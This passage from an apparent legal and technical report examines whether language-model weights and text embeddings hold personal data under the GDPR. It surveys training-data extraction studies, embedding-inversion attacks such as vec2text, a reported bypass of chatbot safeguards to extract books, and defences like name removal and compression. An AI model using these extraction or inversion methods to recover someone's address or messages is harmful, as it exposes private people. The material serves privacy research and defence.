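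The EDPB's test applies to any person in the training data, and an average can hide the people at risk. Suppose the coffee-machine company's adapter has a 0.1% chance of leaking an address on each query about Anna or either of two other customers, and no chance for the other 29,997. The average chance across all customers is one in ten million. An engineer who sends one prompt about each customer has a 0.3% chance of seeing any leak, while a stranger who sends 1,000 prompts about Anna has a 63% chance of getting her address. The engineer would do better to calculate $p_z$ for every customer. The company has both the tickets and the weights, so this takes one run of the model per customer and no sampling. A different prompt might still give a higher probability.

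### Repetition, size and prompt length

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers generated large amounts of text, picked out 1,800 samples to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. The check confirmed that 604 came from that data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the web.

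Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant rather than to continue text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023).

Carlini and colleagues also studied repetition, using a web page that listed Reddit links different numbers of times. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. OpenAI trained the model on the data about 12 times, so a link that appeared 33 times was used in training roughly 400 times. Removing duplicate documents would not have reduced this repetition, because all the copies were on one page.

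The smallest GPT-2 reproduced none of the links when given the same prompt. A larger model has more weights to adjust, so it can fit one unusual string with less damage to its other predictions.

A longer prompt makes extraction easier because it rules out other continuations. "Please send the new pump to" could precede any customer's name, while "Please send the new pump to Anna Keller, Lindenweg" has few likely continuations. Wording also matters. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but after "pi is 3.14159" it produced 799. A failed extraction may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt.

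### How much fits into a model

Hamburg's regulator relied on the fact that Llama 3's training data is far larger than its weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

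Estimates of how much a model can memorise vary by method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight in earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, these estimates amount to 0.8 to 4 gigabytes, whereas Morris and colleagues put Llama 3's training text at about 7,000 gigabytes.

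That supports Hamburg's claim that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set, but it doesn't rule out recovering one person's data. Eight unknown digits of a telephone number take about 27 bits to store. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could in principle hold about a billion such numbers if it held nothing else. The adapter has even more capacity relative to its own data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per weight on one model, which is probably an underestimate. At that rate, the company's 6.6 million adapter weights could hold all 30,000 customers' numbers 16 times over. These capacities are only upper limits, and they don't show which data a model has actually kept.

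Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from the real text they used for training. With enough data, their models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training set, so the remaining successes came from general knowledge of language. Membership inference also became close to guessing for the average record. However, scraped training sets contain many duplicates, and an average result reveals little about any one person's record.

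### Whole books from the weights

The best evidence that averages mislead comes from copyright research. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time prompting the model with 50 tokens from the book and calculating the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

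By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of sampled passages from the collection of books, but it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost in full. The share of a book within passages that had at least a 1% chance of extraction varied enormously:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
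| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With the first few words of *Harry Potter* as a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole book.

Cooper and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain these results by running the same test on books published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable passage had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

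*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, because open models lack many of the safeguards on commercial chatbots. The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 just by asking the models to continue the text. After bypassing the safeguards of the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced these four, but the experiment shows that a model can memorise a long text and that refusals do not reliably prevent its extraction.

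None of this measures how much personal data can be recovered. Popular books appear in the training set many times, in full and in quotations, but Anna's address may appear only once.

### Recall or a good guess

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, did measure personal data. They worked with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and checked by hand 483 e-mail addresses, IP addresses and telephone numbers from that data. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. Converted from percentages to counts, the exact matches were:

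| Type of data | Items tested | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 214 | 5 | 27 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Telephone numbers | 142 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 483 | 13 | 40 | 66 |

The largest model repeated 13.6% of the items and almost a fifth of the e-mail addresses. The figures for telephone numbers are based on very few matches. The sample also doesn't show how many different people were affected, since one address can appear on thousands of pages.

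Some of these matches may be guesses. A model that has just read "Anna Keller" can write anna.keller@gmail.com without ever having seen the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages on three multilingual models. For each item they measured how much of the answer $s$ was already in the prompt $p$:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}.$$

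When prompted with the original text, the largest model tested reproduced 1.08% of e-mail addresses and 0.23% of telephone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt usually contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the telephone number by one or two digits. When less than half of the answer overlapped with the prompt, the success rate fell almost to zero. When the prompt contained only personal details such as a name, about 80% of the e-mail addresses the models got right were Gmail addresses, and most followed common name patterns. Membership inference did little better than chance.

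Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overstates the privacy risk. This is convincing for e-mail addresses built from names. It doesn't fully explain the Pythia results, because an IP address can't be guessed from a person's name, although the same address may have appeared earlier in the prompt. The training data also differ, and their models reproduced far fewer e-mail addresses even before any correction for overlap. They did not test fine-tuned models or attackers with access to the weights. Even if the rate is close to zero across many thousands of people, a model may still reliably reproduce the data of a few.

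Other experiments give the model no information about the person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 prompts to GPT-J, each consisting of a blank e-mail header. GPT-J's training data includes the Enron e-mails, a large archive from a bankrupt energy company, and the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from that archive. A match with the training data is better evidence of memorisation than an address that only looks real. But if a company forms its addresses from employees' names, a model could still produce some without having memorised them, by combining common names with the company's domain.

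Checking for correct guesses made by chance is especially important with short strings. For a 50-token passage to reach Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.1%, the model must give each token a probability of about 87% on average. A six-token address needs only about 32% per token. If Anna's street has 100 houses, a model trained on no data about her may still give "14" a 1% chance. A company testing its adapter therefore needs a control, such as running the same prompts on the base model. If the adapter gives "14" a 60% chance and the base model gives it 1%, the tickets are the likely source. Staufer's correction for similar names has the same purpose as this control.

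A model's correct guess at Anna's e-mail address still matters to her, because it gives a stranger the address. But the guess is poor evidence that the weights contain the address, since the stranger could have made the same guess without a model.

### Private people

Staufer found that models learn more about people with a large web presence, which is consistent with the difference in how much text can be recovered from *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Results for politicians are therefore weak evidence of how much can be recovered about the average private person.

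How often a person's data is repeated in training data depends only partly on fame. Someone who has posted 300 times to a public mailing list, with her telephone number under every message, may be easier to extract than a minor celebrity. The 16 GPT-2 samples with private individuals' contact details show that obscurity alone does not protect people. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026) reports that birthdays, e-mail addresses and home addresses are particularly prone to leak from current models.

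A developer cannot test for every person in scraped text, but it could search the training data for contact details that appear many times and test those first.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who has downloaded the weights escapes the provider's filters and query limits, and can also choose how the software picks tokens.

An attacker who has the weights can compute the probability the model gives to any candidate answer. Suppose a former partner knows that Anna lives in Lindenweg but not at which number. He can have the model score every number from 1 to 200 in a few minutes and pick the one that stands out, even if the model would almost never write it in an ordinary answer. This works less well when he has no idea what to look for, since he needs candidates to score. It fails if the model learned nothing about her address, because the top-scoring number will then be a common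 house number.

Testing a model through a chatbot therefore cannot show that its weights are safe to publish. Recovering personal data directly from the weights also does not show that the chatbot would disclose it, because the provider's filters might block it.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights contain the works used to train it. Both cases concerned copyright, but the arguments resemble those about personal data.

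GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT gave users the lyrics when they asked for them by song title. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in its answers. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and did not require GEMA to show where in the model they were. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the key finding as being that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed" in the models. The case is under appeal.

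Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects to treating incidental memorisation as copying and argues that the judgment stretches the meaning of "reproduction" too far. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, criticises some of the court's language but accepts the result, arguing that weights are no different in principle from bits on a hard drive.

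The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left the question of whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court held that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy. The court found that the weights had learned patterns and features and had never stored the pictures' visual information (Simkins, *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, 2025). In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal, citing the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

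The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court inferred that the model contained the lyrics because they appeared in ChatGPT's answers, while the London court decided on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. Cooper and colleagues' results are consistent with both, since a model can hold one work in full and almost nothing of another.

Two points in the Munich court's reasoning also apply to personal data. If a model can contain lyrics as probabilities spread over many weights, the numerical form does not by itself rule out that it contains an address. And if a songwriter doesn't have to locate the lyrics in the weights, it is hard to see why Anna should have to locate her address. Both points count against Hamburg's 2024 position, although the Munich court was not applying the GDPR. The court also dismissed a personality rights claim, but that claim concerned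 altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters, not private information.

Other parts of the copyright reasoning apply poorly to personal data. Copyright protects the wording of a work and not bare facts, whereas a date of birth is personal data however it is worded, and may be even if it is incorrect. The GDPR's test for anonymity also depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, so a court could find that a model contains a copy for copyright purposes even if the model counts as anonymous under the GDPR.

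Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even if Getty wins, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into Britain, so a developer might avoid copyright liability by hosting its model abroad. The GDPR, by contrast, also covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, so moving the server would not exempt them.

An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns a model's answers, which can contain personal data even according to Hamburg's 2024 paper. The hardest part of Munich's reasoning to apply to personal data in the weights is the proof, because a model can guess a house number correctly but would not reproduce a whole song by chance.

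## Whether an embedding is personal data, and for whom

Much of the dispute about weights is over whether a model kept anything from Anna's tickets at all. But the embedding model computed each vector in the coffee-machine company's search store from one passage, so the vector for Anna's ticket depends on her ticket and no other customer's. The Danish comparison with a statistical report therefore doesn't fit embeddings. The open questions are narrower. They are whether someone who has only the numbers can recover the text, and whether the text can then be linked to Anna.

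### Guessing a text from its vector

Nobody can simply run an embedding model backwards. But anyone who can use the model can test a guess, by embedding it and checking how close the result comes to the target. Given a stolen vector $e$ and an embedding model $\phi$, the attacker is looking for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction as $e$. Trying every text is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{160}$ texts of 32 tokens. Attackers therefore train models to make good guesses.

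An early attack, in Song and Raghunathan's *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, but not their order. By 2023, according to *ctELM* (2026), researchers had trained a model to write out the original sentence one token at a time. The best-known method, vec2text, came later that year from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It works in four steps:

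1. The attacker embeds millions of ordinary texts with the same embedding model, which gives pairs of texts and vectors.
2. A language model trained on these pairs, the inverter, takes the stolen vector and writes a first guess.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares its vector with the stolen one.
4. A second language model, the corrector, receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a better guess. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the guesses stop getting closer.

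For Anna's ticket, the first guess might be "Send a replacement pump to Anna, Linden Road". Its vector would be close to the target but not identical, and the corrector would have learned in training which changes of wording tend to reduce such a difference.

In its best setting, the vec2text attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, using 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowing only five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spacing.

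| Kind of text | OpenAI (1,536 numbers) | Mistral (1,024) | GTR-base (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The same general prompts, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Computer code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 47.4% figure comes from health prompts typed into a chatbot, so it doesn't show that half of all patient records are recoverable. Many of the prompts began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't test the model without the vector, so some matches may be lucky guesses based on what people usually ask. They did not count how often names or numbers were recovered correctly, which matters most to Anna.

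Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, or about 310 processor-hours. If a processor rents for one euro an hour, the training costs about €310, plus the fees for embedding the training texts. The attacker pays this once and can then use the attack on every vector from that model.

### How much fits into a vector

An embedding vector can have more than enough room for the exact wording of a short text. A vector of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each holds 49,152 bits, while a text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs $32 \times \log_2 100{,}000$, or about 530 bits. The vector therefore has more than 90 times the necessary space, and would still have nearly three times the necessary space with only one bit per number. Its size doesn't support the common assumption, described by Elaasar and Lopes, that embeddings keep the meaning of a text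 and discard its wording.

As with weights, an embedding can have room for a text without containing it. A program that wrote down a passage's length 1,536 times would also fill 49,152 bits, but they would reveal only the length. The experiments also show no consistent link between the length of the vectors and how much text the attack recovers. OpenAI's vectors are the longest of the three and gave the most exact matches. But on reworded prompts, the attack's output overlapped more with the original for GTR-base than for Mistral, even though Mistral's vectors are a third longer.

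### Vectors from an unknown model

Vec2text requires the attacker to know which model made the vectors and to have access to it, so a company might hope to be safe if it keeps the name of its embedding model secret. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using only a collection of vectors from an unidentified model.

The method, vec2vec, translates these vectors into the space of a model that the attacker does have. It relies on all good embedding models putting similar texts close together, which gives their vectors a similar overall shape. Training rewards a translation if a second network can't distinguish the translated vectors from genuine ones, if translating there and back returns the starting vector, and if the distances between texts stay the same. The attacker doesn't need vectors from both models for the same text.

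After translation, a general inversion method revealed some information about up to 80% of 50 company e-mails and up to 67% of tweets, depending on the pair of models. A language model judged whether each output revealed anything, which is a loose standard. One e-mail to a man called John about the day's trades was reconstructed as "future transactions may await John G". This is enough to learn who was writing about what, but far from the original text.

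The attack needs many vectors. With 50,000 from the unknown model, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates 81% of the time, but with 10,000 this fell to about 1%. The coffee-machine company's two million vectors would be plenty. Medical records were harder than tweets because the researchers had trained the translation on questions and answers from Wikipedia. The success rate for medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models.

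Other attacks can use the target's embedding model but need no special training for it. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a corrector that the attacker trains once, on his own model, and can then use against others, including models released later. Zero2Text, a 2026 method summarised in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), requires no training in advance. An ordinary language model proposes sentences. The attacker queries the target's embedding model, gradually learns how its vectors correspond to those of his own model, and uses that correspondence to score the proposals and keep the best.

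Long texts remain the main difficulty for inversion. The best results are for a sentence or two, and *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which repeated the vec2text experiments, found the attack sensitive to text length. A 200-token passage will seldom be recovered word for word. But search systems split documents into short passages to make retrieval more precise, which also makes inversion easier.

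Someone who already suspects what a ticket contains doesn't need an inverter. Anna's former partner, who knows her street but not her house number, could embed 200 versions of her sentence and see which comes closest to a vector in the store. This works only if he knows the wording fairly well and has the same embedding model.

### The shareholders of Banco Popular

Whether vectors are personal data depends partly on who holds them. The leading ruling is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025 (case C-413/23 P).

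In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred the shares of Spain's Banco Popular to Banco Santander. It later asked Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB gave each comment a random code and passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Some of the people complained, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The case fell under a separate regulation for those institutions, but the courts read its provisions in the same way as the GDPR's.

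The court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data as long as somebody has the key. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the safeguards and the safeguards actually prevented it from identifying people in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

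The court set two limits on this. First, if a recipient may pass the data on to someone who could reasonably identify the people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the next holder does with it. Second, although the SRB won on the principle, it lost on the privacy notice. It had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the data is personal for the SRB.

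The judgment also helps Anna. According to the court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. Her complaint that the pump is badly made therefore relates to her even if it contains no other fact about her, though it is personal data only if she is identifiable.

The ruling disrupted the EDPB's work on pseudonymisation. Its draft guidelines of January 2025 had treated pseudonymised data as always personal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB then consulted 115 people from industry, universities, campaign groups and public bodies, and was still working on the text in February 2026. In July it adopted a draft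 of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which assess data separately for each relevant holder. Governments' plans for a separate rule on pseudonymised data could change the position again.

### The company, its vendor and a thief

The vectors of Anna's tickets are personal data for the coffee-machine company because it stores the passages alongside them. Even if it deleted the passages, it could find her vectors without inverting any of them. It would take one of her tickets from its helpdesk software, split and embed it in the same way as before, and look for stored vectors whose cosine similarity to the new ones is almost exactly 1.

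A company might keep the passages on its own server and have a vendor host only the vectors. If the vendor acts on the company's instructions, the EDPB, in its draft, judges whether the vectors are personal data from the company's point of view. They are therefore personal data for the vendor too, and it has a processor's duties. The EDPB reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. In one of its examples, which is very similar, an online retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis, and the data counts as personal for both.

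The position differs if the vendor also uses the vectors for its own purposes, such as improving a search product it sells to others. For that use, the EDPB looks at what the vendor itself could do, and the two conditions from *EDPS v SRB* apply. A vendor that knows the embedding model can train an inverter for a few hundred euros, or hire someone who already has one. A contractual ban on inversion helps less than it seems, because the EDPB doesn't treat it as a legal prohibition and wants it only as a supplement to technical measures. As in the EDPB's test for models, the risk must also be insignificant for every person in the data. A vendor would find that hard to show for two million plain vectors from a known model, because attacks can recover a tenth to a half of short texts.

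A vendor has a stronger argument that an embedding is anonymous if the original text doesn't point to anyone. "The machine leaks after descaling" identifies no one, even if someone reconstructs it perfectly from the vector. The same vector could then be personal data for the company, which can match it to a customer's support ticket, but anonymous for a vendor that uses it independently and has no customer numbers to link it to.

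Theft complicates the analysis because the court disregards means of identification that the law prohibits. The EDPB's draft presumes that people obey the law, but allows evidence to rebut this, such as weak security or earlier break-ins at similar organisations. It lists cybercriminals among those whose abilities may matter. It makes little sense to assume that hackers who have stolen the vectors will refrain from inverting them.

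The vectors were personal data for the company all along, so the GDPR applies to it whether or not the thief can identify anyone. The theft is a data breach, and if the risk to customers is high, the company must tell them as well as the regulator. Article 34 waives the duty to tell customers if safeguards such as encryption made the data unintelligible to the thief. Given the vec2text results, a company would be unwise to rely on that exception for plain embeddings, even though they look unintelligible. If the vectors were anonymous for a holder, the EDPB expects that holder to check after an incident whether people have become identifiable and whether it now has duties of its own.

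### Face and voice templates

Systems that recognise faces or voices also use embeddings. A face-recognition model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. Security engineers call this list a template.

The law treats biometric templates more strictly than text embeddings. Article 4 defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Inversion hardly matters here, because anyone who has Anna's face template and a new photograph of her can compare the two and recognise her without reconstructing the original picture. Two text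 embeddings that lie close together usually show only that two people wrote about the same subject, such as leaking pumps.

How an embedding is classified depends on its purpose as well as its medium. If the coffee-machine company records calls, transcribes them and embeds the transcripts, it has text embeddings. If it also stores a voice template so that the system can greet Anna by name when she rings, it is processing biometric data. A text embedding can instead be sensitive because of what the text is about. If Anna mentions in a ticket that she hasn't been able to lift the machine since her operation, the vector may carry information about her health.

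### What protection costs in search quality

The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation discuss how the technique can help holders of personal data comply with Article 25 (SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, 2025). Article 25 also calls for limits on who can access the data, which are more awkward to apply in a vector store than in an ordinary database.

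Companies usually grant access by role. *HONEYBEE* (2025), on access control in vector databases, explains that users may see whatever any of their roles allows. Suppose a warehouse worker at the company may read 2% of the stored passages, and his permissions are unrelated to the subject of his question. If the system fetches the ten nearest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, an average of 0.2 passages will remain. To give him ten, it would have to fetch about 500. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that filtering a shared index misses relevant results unless the system fetches extra, while a separate index for each combination of roles uses a great deal of memory. Ten roles allow 1,023 combinations, so practical systems divide the vectors into fewer groups and accept some duplication.

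Access control gives no protection once someone has copied the whole store. Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk and leaves search results unchanged, because the database decrypts the vectors before comparing them. That decryption also means encryption doesn't stop an intruder who controls the running server. In its draft, the EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymity but stresses that encryption is meant to be reversible, so the controller has to consider who could decrypt the data.

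Some engineers therefore disguise the vectors in a way that still allows searching. One method multiplies every vector by a secret rotation matrix $T$. Since $(Tq) \cdot (Tp) = q \cdot p$ for any query $q$ and passage $p$, the search results don't change. In a test on 500 vectors reported in *Ghost Vectors* (2026), the rotation cut the overlap between reconstructed and original text from 0.207 to 0.073, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the attacker found $T$ in the server's configuration files and reversed the rotation, the overlap rose to 0.215. The company would have to keep $T$ away from the vendor and rotate its queries before sending them. Even then, a rotation preserves every distance between the vectors, which Jha and colleagues' method exploits. Multiplying vectors by a secret number is weaker still, because an attacker can undo it by scaling each one back to length 1, as *Shadow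 Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out.

Random noise harms search more visibly. If engineers add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ numbers, the vector moves by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its match with any one query changes by only about $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and 1,536 numbers, a vector of length 1 moves by about 0.39, while its search scores shift by about 0.01. Inversion has to work from the displaced vector, whereas search is affected only by the smaller shift in scores. Even that shift will reorder some results among two million passages, because many of their scores differ by less than 0.01, and more noise makes this worse.

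The evidence on adding noise to embeddings is discouraging. *Shadow Queries* concludes that retrieval stays effective only if the noise is minimal, and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* concludes that noise this mild does not stop its attack. *TextCrafter* (2025) uses noise calibrated to hide personal details, but finds the same basic trade-off between protection and accuracy.

Compression has done better in tests. Many vector stores already round each number to fewer bits to save memory, and *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that this kept search quality stable and sharply reduced what vec2text could recover. An attacker who trains on rounded vectors may be able to recover some of the lost text. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) replaces the vectors with approximations derived from a different embedding model. The recovered text's overlap with the original fell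 to between 16% and 30% of its former level, while the search lost about 1% of the relevant results among the top 300. That is a small loss for the protection gained, but the test used ordinary vec2text, and an attacker who knew about the defence could prepare for it.

Keeping identifiers apart from the vectors does not reduce search quality. The SRB similarly kept the names and the key from the staff who read the comments. The coffee-machine company could store random passage numbers with its vectors and keep the table linking those numbers to customers in a separate system that fewer people can access. The company could also use the table to find which vectors to delete when Anna asks.

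This separation achieves little if her name is in the passage itself, because inversion may recover it. Removing names and addresses before embedding, as the German authorities advise for retrieval systems, prevents this, and unlike noise or rotation, it still works if the attacker knows exactly what the company did. Staff who search the store for "Anna Keller" will then find nothing, but they can look her up in the customer database. A question about leaking pumps should return much the same passages as before.

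## Design choices that limit memorisation in training and fine-tuning

The coffee-machine company can remove names from its tickets before fine-tuning as well as before embedding. The developer of the base model has more options, including which websites to train on and which training method to use. How much Article 25 can require of either depends on which safeguards are ready for use rather than still experimental.

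### What developers collect

In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB acknowledges that with current technology nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. The decisions a developer makes before training therefore matter a great deal. The EDPB accepts that data minimisation doesn't forbid training on very large amounts of data, but it expects developers to work out what they need before they start scraping. They should consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria, and leave out categories they don't need, such as bank transactions or locations. They should also avoid sites used mainly by children and sites that refuse scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not open.

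*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, indicates how much data developers lose by respecting such refusals. The developers collected the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and applied them to pages gathered as far back as 2013. They lost about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest, which a developer can tolerate. The measure does less for individuals, because robots.txt records the site owner's wishes. If the owner of the coffee forum never objected to scraping, Anna's post stays in the training data even if she objects.

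The EDPB's draft covers only private organisations that train generative AI on data scraped from outside sources, so it doesn't apply to the company's own tickets. The EDPB took comments until the end of October. EPIC, an American privacy group, urged it to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal, and objected that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for many kinds of buyer. The draft still covers a developer that buys a broker's dataset, but by then the broker has collected the data without any of the recommended checks.

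The EDPB lets developers who rely on legitimate interests count output filters in their favour. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, objects that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights because the data remains in the weights. This is right about downloadable weights, but if only the operator can access the model, a filter that reliably blocks Anna's address does protect her from strangers. The objection also does not apply to the EDPB's other suggestions, such as excluding a website or removing duplicates, because these change what the model learns.

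Some data should not go into training at all. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on e-mails and direct messages that their AI agents could read in users' accounts. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It makes no exception for messages that a company has filtered first. The companies, which the statement does not name, have promised not to go ahead.

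The regulator was also concerned about the people at the other end of the correspondence. If Anna's sister connects an agent to her mailbox, the agent can read Anna's letters without Anna knowing it exists. The support tickets are a harder case because they are private correspondence in the ordinary sense, but Anna wrote them to the company itself. The statement isn't a formal decision and doesn't mention Article 25, so it leaves open how far the ban extends to a helpdesk.

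### Removing names and addresses

Filtering by pattern requires few resources and catches data with a recognisable format. The Apertus developers searched for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. They did not do this in mathematical texts and computer code, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. They did not search for names, streets or telephone numbers, so "Please send the new pump to Anna Keller, Lindenweg 14" would have gone into the training data unchanged.

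General filtering leaves a good deal of personal data in training text. Many developers have used C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of filtered English web text. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* reports that birthdays make up 0.07% of it, e-mail addresses 0.04% and home addresses 0.03%. These percentages are small, but they can matter in a collection this large. The researchers also asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent e-mail address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. However, public figures are the easiest people to learn about, and a consistent address may not be correct.

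Software that recognises names finds more personal data than pattern matching does, but it still misses some. If the 50,000 tickets contain 100,000 names and addresses and the software finds 98% of them, 2,000 remain. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) notes that anonymising text is difficult even for human annotators, because it takes more than spotting fixed categories such as names. For example, a ticket from "the café by the station that burned down in May" contains no name, but many local people could identify the owner.

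The company should replace the personal data it finds with placeholders instead of simply deleting it. The EDPB suggests doing this for names and other direct identifiers in training text. The assistant then learns to write "We will send the pump to [ADDRESS]", and ordinary software fills in the address from the customer database. Even apart from privacy, this is better for a support assistant than training on real addresses, because a memorised address may be out of date.

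### Removing duplicates

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how much repetition matters. They trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens and mixed in passages from old books, each a set number of times. For each number of repetitions there were 500 passages. They then gave the finished model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked how much of the rest it reproduced without a single error. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, gave these results:

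| Times in the training data | Longest error-free continuation (tokens) | Passages continued to that length, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 2 |
| 16 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 46 |
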